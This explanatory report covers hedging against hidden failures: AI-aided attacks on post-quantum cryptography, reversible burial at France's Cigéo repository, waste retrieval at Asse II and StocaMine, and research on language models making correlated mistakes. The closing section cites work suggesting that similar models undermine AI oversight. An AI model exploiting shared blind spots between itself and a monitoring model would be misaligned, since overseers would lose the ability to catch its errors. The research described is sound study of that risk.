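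A quick switch can also be a mistake. In 2026 Daniel Simon, whose earlier work had helped inspire Shor's, claimed a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems. Three other researchers then proved that it could not work, according to the 15 August update to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026). An organisation that had abandoned lattices on hearing the claim would have switched needlessly. After Anthropic's lattice papers, Ryan advised users of the new standards to do nothing for now, because a rushed change was more likely to expose their data than the attack was.

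Cryptographic agility, the ability to switch algorithms, is also of little use without another algorithm to switch to. The NSA asks owners of sensitive systems to build in this ability, but it approves only ML-KEM for post-quantum key exchange.

### Whether different mathematics fails separately

The plan assumes that an idea that breaks lattice-based methods will not also break those based on codes or hash functions. In the past, this was more likely because cryptographers tended to specialise, so progress against one family of methods did not mean progress against the others. An AI model can work on every family in the same week. Methods with unrelated mathematics could then fail together, as separately written programs do, because better AI would make all of them easier to break.

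There are some signs of this already. The project that weakened HAWK also improved an attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher with quite different mathematics. The CIRG panel mentions further attacks on structured lattices that draw on a theoretical result from OpenAI. If a jump in AI ability broke ML-KEM, attackers could use the same models against HQC the next day, and HQC might not stay secure long enough to justify the switch.

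So far, though, the discoveries have affected only some methods. Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, which lack the repeating pattern, and some of its results strengthened the theory behind them. The undisclosed weaknesses apparently do not affect the post-quantum standards. Green, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, thinks AI has become good at this work at the best possible time, because the world is still choosing its new methods and those that survive will deserve more trust. How much more depends on how thoroughly the models were used to attack them, and the CIRG panel has asked AI companies to report which systems resisted attack and how much effort went into each attempt.

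The family names are also an imperfect guide to how different the methods are. ML-KEM and HQC both hide a secret among equations that contain small errors, and both use a repeating structure to keep their keys short. Project Eleven's *PQ Crypto Registry* describes HQC's structure as a gain in efficiency. Anthropic's attack exploits such structure in lattices. This does not mean that HQC is vulnerable, but a method based on unstructured lattices might be as good a hedge as HQC against this kind of attack, even though it belongs to the same family as ML-KEM. FrodoKEM, the best-known example, needs about 19 kilobytes per exchange.

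Hash-based signatures are probably the safest reserve. The security of SLH-DSA, a hash-based method, depends on little besides its hash function. Almost every other signature method also uses a hash function to condense the message before signing it, so a general failure of hash functions would break the alternatives too.

Key exchange has no equally safe fallback. Green's optimism doesn't extend to the possibility that we live in "Minicrypt", a hypothetical world in which hash functions and signatures can be secure but public-key encryption cannot. In that case ML-KEM, HQC and any hybrid of them would all eventually fail. Two computers would have to share a secret before they first communicated, perhaps on a card sent by courier. Armed forces have long distributed keys by hand, but doing so for online shopping would delay a customer's first purchase from each website.

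## France's nuclear waste repository: reversible by law

French law requires that the burial of the country's most dangerous nuclear waste be reversible for at least a hundred years, so that any better methods developed later can still be used on waste already buried.

Andra, the national radioactive waste agency, plans to bury France's most radioactive waste at Cigéo, a repository about 500 metres down in a layer of clay near Bure in eastern France. It would hold 10,000 cubic metres of high-level waste, from used reactor fuel, and 73,000 cubic metres of long-lived intermediate-level waste, such as metal parts from reactors. These two categories make up 3% of the volume of French radioactive waste but 99% of its radioactivity, according to *L'évaluation de la demande d'autorisation de création (DAC) de Cigéo* (Amblard and Salmon, 2026), a report for the French parliament's science and technology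 office.

Andra expects to seal the repository in about 2150 and rely on the clay to contain the waste without upkeep. A few radioactive elements would still seep out very slowly. Andra calculates that the dose to people at the surface would peak in 710,000 years at about 1/2,000 of the legal limit. These calculations cover only the processes Andra knows about, and reversibility is a hedge against anything it has missed.

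### From three options to one

A 1991 law ordered research into three ways of dealing with the waste: long-term storage at or near the surface, deep burial, and transmutation, which turns long-lived radioactive elements into shorter-lived ones. The law left open whether burial should be reversible, according to *Cigeo réversibilité et récupérabilité* (Laponche, 2024), a study by the founder of Global Chance, a group critical of the project. The government intended to build two underground laboratories, one in granite and one in clay.

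Burial in clay is the only option left. In March 2026 an expert committee on alternatives concluded that none of them was realistic. Transmutation is still experimental and cannot treat waste already set in glass, while surface storage needs maintenance and periodic rebuilding for as long as the waste is dangerous. Amblard and Salmon call the missing research on granite an unkept promise. Clay may well be the better rock, since granite can crack, which is why Sweden puts its waste in expensive copper containers. But France now depends on one method, one site and one kind of rock, so it can hedge through reversibility but has very little diversity.

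A 2006 law made reversibility a condition of any permit and required it to last at least 100 years. It left the details to a later law, which Parliament had to pass before the government could authorise construction.

That law, passed in 2016, defines reversibility as the ability of successive generations either to continue building and operating the repository in stages, or to reconsider earlier choices and manage the waste differently. It also sets several specific requirements, although one senator had warned that the definition would be vague.

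| Requirement | What it means for Cigéo |
|---|---|
| Staged construction | Andra digs the storage cells over many decades and can change the later ones |
| Adaptable design | The site can take waste outside the current plan if energy policy changes |
| Flexible operation | Andra can adjust to changes in deliveries, packaging or the order of closure |
| Retrievability | Machines can take packages back out |
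| Pilot phase | Andra starts with a few cells and tests retrieval, and Parliament then votes on a new law |
| Regular reviews | Andra reviews reversibility at least every five years |
| Closure by law | Only Parliament can authorise final closure |

The 2016 law also postponed Parliament's main vote until after the pilot phase, in about 2060, and the government can now authorise construction by decree. Parliament will then have evidence from a working repository, but most of the money for initial construction, €9.7 billion of an official total of €33.4 billion, will already have been spent and could not be recovered by stopping. Carrying on would look cheaper than starting an alternative from nothing, which is a mild form of lock-in.

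### How the stages would work

Andra plans to begin earthworks in 2028, dig the access tunnels from about 2035, start on the storage cells from about 2040 and put the first radioactive waste underground in about 2050. This timetable comes from *Avis n° 2025-AV-016* (2025), the formal opinion of ASNR, the regulator that replaced ASN and its technical adviser IRSN in 2025. ASNR can forbid Andra to begin a stage until Andra has supplied missing evidence.

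Staging has already been useful in one case. About 18% of the packages in the plan contain waste mixed with bitumen, which can burn. The safety case for these packages is incomplete, so Andra will leave them out of the pilot phase. A research programme on them runs until 2029. If the results are bad, Andra will not have to retrieve the packages, because they will still be at the surface.

Adaptability mainly concerns France's future reactors. The planned inventory covers waste from existing reactors and those the government had authorised by the end of 2016. ASNR found no fundamental obstacle to adding waste from six new EPR2 reactors, or from running the present fleet for 60 years instead of 50. The eight further EPR2s that France may build would need another study. Cigéo must also be able to take used fuel that France now counts as a resource, in case the country stops reprocessing it.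 Any increase in the repository's authorised capacity would need a new permit.

In the pilot phase, Andra would build four cells for intermediate-level waste and a small zone for high-level waste, and put radioactive packages in them for about five years. The law requires all these packages to remain easy to retrieve. Like a staged software release, this short trial could miss faults that develop slowly. The high-level waste in the trial would also be relatively cool. Laponche points out that the much hotter and more radioactive packages would start arriving only around 2080, some twenty years after the vote.

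ASNR wants the pilot phase to lead smoothly into full operation, since stopping and restarting a nuclear site is risky and staff can lose their skills. This is reasonable on safety grounds, but it would put pressure on Parliament to approve the next stage quickly.

### Taking a package back out

Retrieval would mostly reverse the storage process. The crane or trolley that stacked the intermediate-level packages in their large galleries would lift them out. High-level packages would lie one behind another in horizontal tubes more than 100 metres long, and a special robot would pull them out. A funicular would then carry each package in a shielded container up a sloping tunnel to the surface.

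To keep the waste retrievable, every cell needs a concrete or steel lining that can withstand the slow squeezing of the clay for more than a century. The packages must stay intact, with enough room around them for equipment to grip each one. Andra would also record the location of each package, monitor the cells and reserve land at the surface for buildings to receive retrieved waste. It has tested full-size prototypes of the retrieval equipment, and a first demonstration cell for intermediate-level waste is under construction in its underground laboratory, according to Andra's *Cigéo*.

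Corrosion is a serious uncertainty. The steel lining of a high-level cell sits in a cement-based filler, and Andra's first recipe for the filler made the steel corrode at a significant rate. Andra is developing other recipes, but ASNR says this work has not got very far. Rust could make packages harder to move, and radiation from the waste can make the rust radioactive. Amblard and Salmon heard on a visit to the laboratory that robots could clean off the rust before the packages are moved. This may work, but Andra will have to show that robots can do it at the far end of a narrow tube that has been underground for decades.

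Retrieval becomes harder as Andra closes parts of the repository. Andra's application uses an OECD Nuclear Energy Agency scale that has four levels before final closure.

| Level | Where the waste is | What retrieval involves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At the surface, or underground for tests | Ordinary handling |
| 2 | In a cell, behind a shielding wall or plug once the cell is full | Removing the shielding and reversing the storage process |
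| 3 | In a sealed cell with backfill in the access gallery beside it | Digging out the gallery and restoring equipment first |
| 4 | In a zone whose tunnels are filled and sealed | Reopening the zone, then the gallery and the cell |

The 100-year minimum applies to reversibility as a whole. For retrieval, the law requires only a period consistent with the plan for operating and closing the repository. In its application, Andra proposed closing the pilot high-level zone in about 2080, the intermediate-level zone in about 2100 and the main high-level zone in about 2150. If it keeps to those dates, the intermediate-level waste will be at level 2 for at most 50 years, since none will arrive before 2050. High-level packages that arrive just before closure would spend only a few years at that level. Andra calls the closure timetable flexible, so a later government could delay it.

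### Progress by the end of 2026

In January 2023 Andra applied for permission to build Cigéo. ASNR concluded in November 2025 that the safety case was mature enough for this stage, but asked Andra to provide more evidence before operation begins on several points, including fire, corrosion and the risk of hydrogen explosions. Some waste packages give off hydrogen, and corroding steel also produces it. ASNR says that Andra must control the explosion risk to guarantee safe retrieval.

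The National Commission for Public Debate also held a consultation. In their report of 18 June 2026, Amblard and Salmon made seven recommendations, including an extra parliamentary review of reversibility in about 2040. The extra review is a good suggestion because Andra would have begun digging by then, but the repository would contain no waste, so changing course would be much easier than in 2060.

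Local people had expected the public inquiry in the autumn of 2026, but the government brought it forward to 18 May–16 July, so the parliamentary report came out halfway through it. France's official committee on nuclear transparency regretted that nobody had consulted the interested parties about the change.

The inquiry received 3,166 contributions, and in August its five commissioners gave a favourable opinion with two reservations, according to nuclear-news' *Cigéo Nuclear Waste Project Receives Favorable Opinion With Two Reservations* (2026). Both concern the ability to change course. The commissioners want stronger parliamentary control of the pilot phase, particularly its length and extent, and follow-up reviews devoted to reversibility. They thought Andra could resolve the remaining uncertainties during the pilot phase. Yaktu's *Cigéo reçoit un avis favorable, mais pas encore l’autorisation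 de création* (2026) stresses that the opinion is not a permit. The government still has to issue the decree, which Amblard and Salmon thought possible in 2027.

### When it pays to keep the option

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose that keeping a repository retrievable costs 5 and that a hidden defect would cost 100. Suppose also that monitoring finds the defect in time in half of cases, and that removing the waste then avoids the whole loss.

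If the chance of a defect is p, the option saves p × 0.5 × 100 on average, or 50p, which exceeds its cost of 5 only if p is above 10%. At a 20% chance, the average cost is 20 without the option and 15 with it (5 for the option and 10 for defects that monitoring misses). At a 5% chance, the average cost is 5 without the option and 7.5 with it.

This example assumes that retrieval is free. Let C be the cost of staying retrievable, q the chance that monitoring finds a defect in time, L the loss from a defect and R the cost of taking the waste out. The option then pays if

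p > C / (q × (L − R))

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Chance of a defect above which the option pays |
|---|---|
| Original example | 10% |
| Monitoring finds 80% of defects in time | 6% |
| Monitoring finds 10% of defects in time | 50% |
| Taking the waste out costs 40 | 17% |
| Taking the waste out costs 80 | 50% |
| Taking the waste out costs 90 | Never |
| Staying open adds a 2% chance of an accident costing 100 | 14% |

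Under ignorance, nobody can estimate p. The break-even figure is still useful, because people can discuss whether a defect is more or less likely than 10% without agreeing on an exact number. Whatever p is, a design that makes retrieval cheaper or monitoring better is worth more than one that doesn't, provided it costs no more.

The argument can no longer show that the option is worth its price. A planner can still choose without probabilities by minimising regret, which is the gap between what a choice costs and what the best choice would have cost in hindsight. In the original example, the regret from staying retrievable is at most 5. The regret from sealing the waste at once is 95 if there is a defect that monitoring would have found. The rule favours staying retrievable here, and would at any price below 50, however unlikely the defect. A planner who cared only about the worst case would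 seal the waste, because a defect that monitoring misses costs 105 with the option and 100 without it.

Ignorance also affects q, since people design monitoring to find the problems they expect, as EDF did with its reactor pipes. At Cigéo, Andra plans to take many of its measurements in sample cells, so a defect in one ordinary cell could go unnoticed. ASNR says Andra still has to show how well the sample cells represent the rest.

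Many failures would also come too late for reversibility to help. If the clay let radioactive elements through faster than expected, the leak might take thousands of years to reach the surface, long after closure. Monitoring before 2150 is more likely to find damaged packages, fast corrosion or a flaw in the rock around the tunnels.

People can also find mistakes without waiting for a leak. The local information committee at Bure hired a German specialist, Matthias Niemeyer, to check Andra's scenarios for the distant future. He found that Andra's figures for converting radioactivity in the environment into human doses differed from Swiss and German ones by a factor of eight, and that Andra had not considered the irrigation of pasture, which could pass radioactivity to people through milk and meat. Niemeyer judged these points secondary to the safety case as a whole. But his review shows that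 later research could give people a reason to retrieve the waste even if every underground instrument gave normal readings.

Under French law, Andra reviews the option to reverse disposal every five years, and Parliament decides whether to keep it after the pilot phase and again before closure. The law doesn't rely on a calculation of what the option is worth. This process is probably the best available approach when nobody can estimate the odds, but it depends on Parliament getting honest information from the reviews about what is still reversible and what reversing it would cost.

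### A choice for later generations

Supporters of reversibility see it as a matter of fairness. Jean-Yves Le Déaut, who chaired the parliamentary science office in 2016, said reversibility would, for a hundred years, let later generations stop, continue or modify the project. Andra argues that the people who produced the waste have a duty to start dealing with it without binding the five or more generations who will build and run the repository.

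In October 2023 the Constitutional Council ruled that when legislators pass measures that could do grave and lasting harm to the environment, they must preserve later generations' freedom of choice. It held that the provisions on Cigéo met this requirement. But that choice lasts only until the repository is closed, while the *Rapport* of the parliamentary Commission d'enquête sur la sureté et la sécurité des installations nucléaires described the project as a commitment for 10,000 generations.

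Pierre-Franck Chevet, the former head of ASN, told that inquiry that a new technology might be available in a hundred years or so. This is possible, but no such technology is close today, and retrieved waste would have to be stored somewhere in the meantime. *Les revues de réversibilité* (2025), by Anccli, the national association of local nuclear information committees, raises the question of what would happen to retrieved waste that Cigéo could no longer accept. Without an answer, France might retrieve waste and have nowhere to put it, much as a system designed to switch cryptographic algorithms needs a second algorithm to switch to.

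Andra could bring a single faulty package to the surface, repair it and store it again without needing a new technology or another site. Reversibility therefore protects better against faulty packages than against a problem with the clay, which could force France to find room for all 83,000 cubic metres at once.

### Whether the choice is real

Laponche accepts that retrieval is feasible while the cells and galleries remain open, if the pilot phase demonstrates this. But he thinks retrieval is already difficult at level 2 and "totally illusory" after further closure, so he wants Andra to leave every cell and gallery open until the final closure of the whole repository.

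"Illusory" is too strong, because Andra's application describes how workers would reopen a sealed zone. But Laponche is right that retrieval can be possible without being practical. In the worked example, the option never pays once taking the waste out costs 90, even though the waste is still retrievable. A government facing that cost would probably leave the waste in place even if it suspected a defect.

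Laponche also complains that the application's impact summary gives no cost for the different ways of keeping Cigéo reversible, and that reversibility was not among the criteria Andra used to compare closure schedules. Many of Andra's retrieval scenarios involve clean packages that are easy to reach. A few cover contaminated packages but still assume that machines can handle them, whereas a damaged package stuck behind others would be difficult to retrieve.

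Andra replies that people should take waste out only if this has some advantage, including in safety, over leaving it there. That is a sensible rule for deciding whether to retrieve waste, but a poor reason to let retrieval become expensive, because the people who decide may know something that Andra does not know now.

Anccli wants the first review, in about 2028, to include a study of what retrieval would cost from different positions in the repository. It wants later reviews to list what can no longer be undone and include independently checked results from retrieval tests. This would make it easier to notice if the repository became reversible in name only. The French state has already broken one promise of reversibility, at the StocaMine toxic waste site.

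### The risks of staying open

Safety specialists worry about keeping the repository open, because until it is closed and can rely on the rock, it needs ventilation, maintenance, fire protection and trained staff. Most of the experts who spoke to Amblard and Salmon thought the operating phase was the most dangerous part of the project. Retrieval would add to the danger, because workers or machines could drop a package or start a fire. Jean-Paul Minon, a member of the national commission that evaluates waste research, stressed that any decision to retrieve waste needs a justification, since handling the packages exposes people to radiation.

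An open repository also depends on a stable society. In 2013 IRSN argued against long-term surface storage because nobody can guarantee that people will maintain it forever. The same concern applies to a repository that stays open until 2150, although for a much shorter time. A war or a long economic collapse could leave it half full and without ventilation or pumps. Andra has agreed to study what would happen if people abandoned the site during operation, and whether it could be closed early to limit the harm.

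These objections are good reasons not to keep Cigéo open indefinitely, but some of the risk would exist without reversibility. Filling the repository will take about a century, and the tunnels need ventilation and staff for most of that time. Reversibility adds risk by delaying the closure of cells that are already full. Sealing them early is also dangerous because construction crews would be working near radioactive deliveries, which is one reason Andra gives for not closing individual parts of a zone early. The law also requires that reversibility not compromise safety, so ASNR has grounds to refuse an arrangement it considers too dangerous.

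The two duties to later generations can conflict. Leaving the repository open preserves their freedom to choose but leaves them the work of running it and the risk of accidents. Sealing it early spares them the work but makes it much harder to correct a mistake. Closing the repository in stages is a reasonable compromise if reviewers are frank about what is lost at each stage.

A separate reserve to pay for retrieving the waste could reduce the conflict. Waste producers already have to set aside funds to build, run and close Cigéo. An energy analyst told Amblard and Salmon that the whole project amounts to 1% to 2% of the cost of producing nuclear electricity, and in 2012 France's audit office calculated that doubling the project's estimated cost would make that electricity about 1% more expensive to produce. Amblard and Salmon recommend adding a safety margin for construction, operation,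 monitoring and closure, but they don't mention retrieval. A retrieval reserve would probably add little to electricity bills today. Without one, a later generation that found a defect might have the right to remove the waste but be unable to pay for it.

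## Getting buried waste back out: Asse and StocaMine

Andra has not yet buried any waste at Cigéo, so its promise of reversibility is untested. At two older sites, both in mines in salt deposits, governments have already had to decide whether to take waste back out. A 2013 law requires retrieval at Asse II in northern Germany, although nobody had planned for it. At StocaMine in Alsace, the French state is permanently sealing in most of the waste, even though the original permit required reversibility.

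Salt suits permanent burial because the weight of the rock above makes it flow slowly into any gap and eventually enclose whatever is there. This movement, called creep, also closes tunnels and crushes packages, which makes the waste much harder to retrieve.

### Asse II

Between 1967 and 1978, the operators of the Asse mine put about 47,000 cubic metres of low- and intermediate-level radioactive waste into 13 underground chambers, according to *Projektleistungsbericht 2017* (2026), a progress report by BGE, the federal company that now runs the mine. Officially this was a trial, but the mine took almost all of West Germany's waste of this kind, according to the German planning academy ARL (2026). Workers tipped many of the roughly 126,000 drums down a slope and covered them with salt, so they lie in no particular order.

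Miners had earlier dug out salt to within a few metres of the overlying rock. BGE (2025) describes this as mining in a narrow fold. Salt water has been coming in since 1988, and the inflow averages about 12.8 cubic metres a day. BGE can easily pump this out if it catches the water before it reaches the waste.

For years BGE collected most of the water on a plastic sheet 658 metres down. From 2023 the flow there fell sharply, and much more water appeared lower down, where it threatened to enter the waste chambers. BGE found the main flow again in June 2025 by drilling under the sheet. In March 2026 BGE traced the water to a crack, and now collects about 12.5 cubic metres a day there.

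A safety review in 2009 could not rule out an inflow too large to control. If that happened, BGE would fill selected chambers, flood the mine with a salt solution and seal the shafts with the waste still inside. To limit the damage, it has built 50 underground barriers and plans 34 more. It has found nowhere to send the extra water, which could reach 500 cubic metres a day. Every company it asked refused to take it.

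The 2013 law requires BGE to close the mine without delay and to retrieve the waste first, unless retrieval becomes too dangerous for workers or the public. The tunnels beside the chambers are too damaged to use. BGE therefore needs a new shaft and about 4.7 kilometres of new tunnels, according to BGE's *Planungsstand zur Errichtung Schacht Asse 5* (2026). Digging them will produce 250,000 cubic metres of salt, about five times the volume of the waste.

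BGE had planned to start retrieval in 2033. In April 2026 it abandoned that date and gave no new one. BGE's *Construction of Asse 5 shaft pushes back retrieval* (2026) explains that the new shaft's winding gear could be ready in 2039, and that work on the tunnels can begin only then.

The preparations alone will cost about €4.7 billion, or €37,000 a drum, give or take 30%, according to a BGE estimate quoted in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Fortgang, Kostenentwicklung und Verwaltungssteuerung bei der Rückholung der radioaktiven Abfälle* (2026). In 2011 a newspaper reported that a ministry had estimated the retrieval at €2 billion, according to Junge Welt's *Asse* (2011). The government says it still cannot estimate the total. BGE's budget for Asse in 2026 is €269 million, so 13 years at that rate would cost taxpayers about €3.5 billion.

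The delay also raises the risk of an uncontrollable inflow of water. If the chance of one were 1% a year, the chance over those 13 years would be 12%; at 5% a year, it would be 49%. Nobody knows the true figure. Lower Saxony's environment minister insists in the Niedersächsisches Umweltministerium's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* that retrieval must not be called into question. Local people have good reason to want that assurance, but the law requires BGE to stop if the danger becomes unacceptable, so someone has to keep checking whether it has.

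### StocaMine

In 1997 the prefect, who represents the French state locally, allowed the company StocaMine to store up to 320,000 tonnes of hazardous industrial waste in a potash mine at Wittelsheim. The permit was for 30 years and required the storage to be reversible. On 10 September 2002 a fire broke out in storage block 15, and deliveries never resumed. The mine then held about 44,000 tonnes.

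Removal at StocaMine began only in 2014. By 2017 the operator had taken out most of the waste containing mercury and some of the pesticide waste. About 42,000 tonnes remained, including arsenic, asbestos and incinerator residues. The state decided to leave it there, and years of litigation followed.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| March 2017 | The prefect allows the waste to stay indefinitely |
| October 2021 | The appeal court in Nancy annuls this permission |
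| January 2023 | The Strasbourg court stops interim sealing works |
| September 2023 | The prefect grants a new permission |
| November 2023 | Strasbourg judges suspend it |
| February 2024 | The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, lifts the suspension |
| June 2025 | The Strasbourg court upholds the permission |

In 2023 the Tribunal administratif de Strasbourg objected to the prefect's use of interim powers for works meant to be permanent (*Stocamine : les travaux de confinement des déchets ne peuvent pas être poursuivis*, 2023). A year later the Conseil d'État found the works urgent, according to the campaign group Notre Affaire à Tous (2024). By July 2026 contractors had finished eight of the twelve concrete barriers and filled in block 15, according to DREAL Grand Est's presentation to the site's monitoring committee, *Commission de suivi de site du 02 juillet 2026*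 (2026).

### What defeated the promise

According to the judgment of the Tribunal administratif de Strasbourg (2025), studies in 2018 and 2020 had found that the waste could be removed only if work started quickly. When France's geological survey inspected the mine in February 2023, the tunnels were closing too fast for those plans. One of the shafts had also corroded so badly that workers would have to fill it within five years. Repairing it instead would have left the mine without the second exit that miners need for safety.

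The other main obstacle was the risk to workers, who had dealt with sagging roofs and crushed, torn bags during the partial removal. Opponents of sealing pointed out that this work had ended without a major accident, but the court did not accept that as proof that removing the rest would be safe. It also found that robots could not yet empty block 15.

The pace of the earlier work supports the court. The operator removed roughly 2,000 tonnes in about three years. At that rate, the remaining 42,000 tonnes would take about 60 years. A full clearance would probably go faster, since workers would not have to pick out particular packages, but it would have to go many times faster to finish before the tunnels closed. Sealing has risks for workers too. In March 2026 a man fell 3.2 metres from scaffolding at one of the barriers but suffered only bruises.

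StocaMine had little income after the fire, because customers had filled only about 14% of the permitted capacity. MDPA, the state-owned potash company that took over, had stopped mining and was being wound up. The Nancy court annulled the first permission because MDPA lacked the technical and financial means to look after the waste indefinitely. There was no reserve to pay for removing the waste. Opposition members of the Assemblée nationale later proposed a new fund of €456 million, or about €11,000 a tonne.

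The court found no evidence that StocaMine had regularly done the upkeep that the permit required to keep the store reversible. It called this regrettable but irrelevant, because it had to judge the permission on the mine's present condition. That rule is sensible for deciding what is safe now, but it also means that an operator can escape a promise of reversibility by neglecting the upkeep for long enough.

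By 2023 sealing was probably the better choice. In the worst case modelled, polluted salt water would reach the Alsace aquifer in about a thousand years, and mercury would exceed the drinking-water limit over an area roughly 105 metres by 50. Removal would have put workers at risk much sooner. But this calculation depends on knowing what is in the mine, and the court accepted that doubts remained about exactly what the waste was. The state had a much better choice soon after the fire, when the tunnels were in better condition, but it took twelve years to begin even a partial removal.

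### Harder to retrieve, but not always safer

The Nuclear Energy Agency's retrievability scale has two more levels after the four that Andra uses for Cigéo. At level 5, the whole repository is closed, so retrieving the waste requires digging a new shaft or reopening an old one. At level 6, in the distant future, the packages have decayed and people would have to mine the waste itself.

Each step up the scale makes retrieval harder but should add passive safety, protection that works without staff, pumps or maintenance. At Asse and StocaMine, retrieval became harder without this benefit. The drums at Asse lie under salt in closed chambers, which would put them at about level 3, but workers still have to collect the water every day. At StocaMine, the tunnels squeezed shut around packages that had no finished seals. A repository can therefore lose its reversibility through decay, without gaining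 the safety that deliberate closure provides.

The barriers at StocaMine should now provide some passive safety, but they block access to the waste. The regional authority asked the court to keep the sealed store reversible for at least 100 years, the same minimum as at Cigéo. The court refused, finding that keeping a way in would seriously weaken the seals. It also had to apply the constitutional principle, set out in the Cigéo case, that later generations should keep their freedom of choice. It held that sealing best protected their water and so their ability to meet their own needs. This is reasonable once removal is impossible, but it protects later generations' water without preserving their freedom to choose what to do with the waste.

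### Rules in other countries

Other countries' rules for high-level waste and used fuel differ greatly in how much they require.

| Country | What must remain possible | Until when | Who pays for disposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Retrieving used fuel, for safety or for its value | A start at any time in the first 50 years of filling, unless the regulator sets another period | A federal fund, from a charge on nuclear electricity that the government stopped collecting in 2014 |
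| Switzerland | Retrieval without great effort | Closure, which follows a monitoring period | Reactor operators, through a fund |
| Germany (site-selection law) | Retrieval during operation, then recovery by mining | 500 years after closure | A public fund that operators paid into in 2017 |
| Finland | No general legal requirement now, though the government's 2000 approval of the project expected retrieval to be possible | No fixed date | Power companies, through a state fund |
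| Sweden | No specific requirement, and any step that eases retrieval must not weaken safety | No fixed date | Reactor owners, through a fund |

Germany's requirement that waste be recoverable for 500 years mainly affects the design. The containers must still be fit to handle after that time, and later generations must be able to find them, but nobody has to keep the tunnels open. The drums at Asse would fail to meet these requirements after about 50 years.

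Strict rules do not necessarily make waste easier to retrieve. Sweden requires very little retrievability, but its plan puts used fuel in strong copper canisters, each in its own hole in hard rock that barely moves. StocaMine was legally required to keep its storage reversible, but it stored much of its waste in bags, in rock that was closing in around them.

The last column covers disposal, and a fund for disposal may not hold money for retrieval. Swiss operators must build up enough money to cover disposal after their reactors close, and their contributions are based on a new cost estimate every five years, according to swissnuclear's *Kostenstudie 2011 (KS11)* (2011). Regulators could fairly easily add retrieval to such an estimate, which would at least show whether anyone could afford it.

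### What real reversibility needs

The store's design matters most, because it is the hardest thing to add later. Asse has a law requiring retrieval, a responsible company and access to the federal budget, all of which StocaMine lacked. Thirteen years after the law, BGE has still not retrieved any drums, largely because it first has to build the access that a retrievable store would have had from the start.

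Equipment needs testing under realistic conditions before anyone depends on it. In 2006 Sweden's waste company freed a full-size canister from swollen clay in its underground laboratory. BGE is testing an excavator and several drum grabs, but until recently it did not know what condition some of the drums were in. It applied in 2018 to look inside the chamber that holds most of the intermediate-level waste, and sent a camera in seven years later, after obtaining a licence and installing a new air filter.

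The money for removing waste has to be kept where the operator can't spend it and where it would survive the operator's failure. A store is most likely to need emptying after an accident, which is also when customers stop paying. Collecting a deposit on each tonne as it arrives would avoid this problem. A deposit of €11,000 a tonne might have made StocaMine too expensive to open, but the state would have learned what keeping its promise of reversibility would cost. A smaller deposit could be enough if removal is unlikely and many sites share the fund.

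Somebody also has to be responsible for using the option to retrieve the waste. At StocaMine, the state owned the operator, MDPA, appointed its liquidator and issued the permit. The court held that this did not prove bias, since MDPA was legally a separate company. But nobody independent had both the duty to check that retrieval was still possible and the power to order it.

Finally, the decision needs a trigger early enough to leave time for removal. Suppose tunnels will remain usable for ten years, hiring and licensing take two, and removal takes six. The operator then has two years to decide, even though the mine will look accessible for much longer. At StocaMine, the permit could have required a decision within a year of any fire, or once the tunnels had narrowed by a set amount. It could also have specified what would happen if nobody decided in time. Without such a rule, the prefect,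 the operator and the courts argued over removal and sealing while the mine became unfit for removal.

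## Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Switching to another AI model is relatively easy, but a second model is a useful backup only if it gets different questions wrong. Several teams have measured how often large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, make the same mistakes. Models clearly fail together more often than they would by chance. It is less clear how much of this comes from similarities between the models and how much from some questions being hard for everyone.

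### What the models have in common

Almost all large language models use the same basic design, the transformer. Their developers train them on much of the same text from the web, then tune them on people's ratings of their answers, which may push different models towards the same kind of reply. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) lists the shared design, training text and tuning method as possible reasons for models to make the same mistakes.

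Models also inherit mistakes from one another, because developers often build a new model on an existing one or train it on another model's answers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) adds that developers test their models on the same benchmarks, and concludes that coming from different companies is weak evidence that two models will fail independently.

Many developers also depend on the same few chipmakers and cloud companies. A failure at one cloud company could put several models out of service at once, but it would not make them give the same wrong answer.

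AI models have plenty of variety. In 2025 a single leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, listed more than 2,000. Balance is much lower, because many products run on the same few models, and Spiro puts the number of major ones at three to five. Suppose three companies each had 30% of the market and twenty others had 0.5% each. On Leinster and Cobbold's measure with q set to 2, those 23 companies would count as only 3.7 companies of equal size, even if their models had nothing in common. Disparity is harder to judge, and most of the research is about it.

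### Measuring shared mistakes

If two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 4% of the questions (0.2 × 0.2). If each also chooses at random among the three wrong options, they give the same wrong answer on a third of those, or about 1.3% of all questions.

Real models can be wrong on the same questions more than 4% of the time, and can choose the same wrong answer more than a third of the time.

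Researchers often describe the first of these with a correlation, which is 0 if two models fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.38 among 15 recent models on a set of hard exam questions. At that correlation, two models that are each right 80% of the time would both fail about 10% of the time, compared with 4% if they failed independently. If 0.38 is also a rough measure of similarity, the 23 companies in the example count as only 1.8 completely different ones.

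*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. It used results from the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, and from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with four-option questions.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
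| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 13% | 33% |
| Change if the two models have the same developer | +7 points | +2 points |
| Change if both models are more accurate (by one standard deviation) | +5 points | +14 points |

Almost every pair of models agreed more than chance would predict. On HELM, accuracy mattered far more to agreement than having the same developer, so a buyer who chooses the best models from two companies may get less variety than expected. A Google model and a model from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

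Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two independent models that are each 80% right should agree on 65.3% of four-option questions, because both are right on 64% and give the same wrong answer on 1.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, their similarity is 0.28. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

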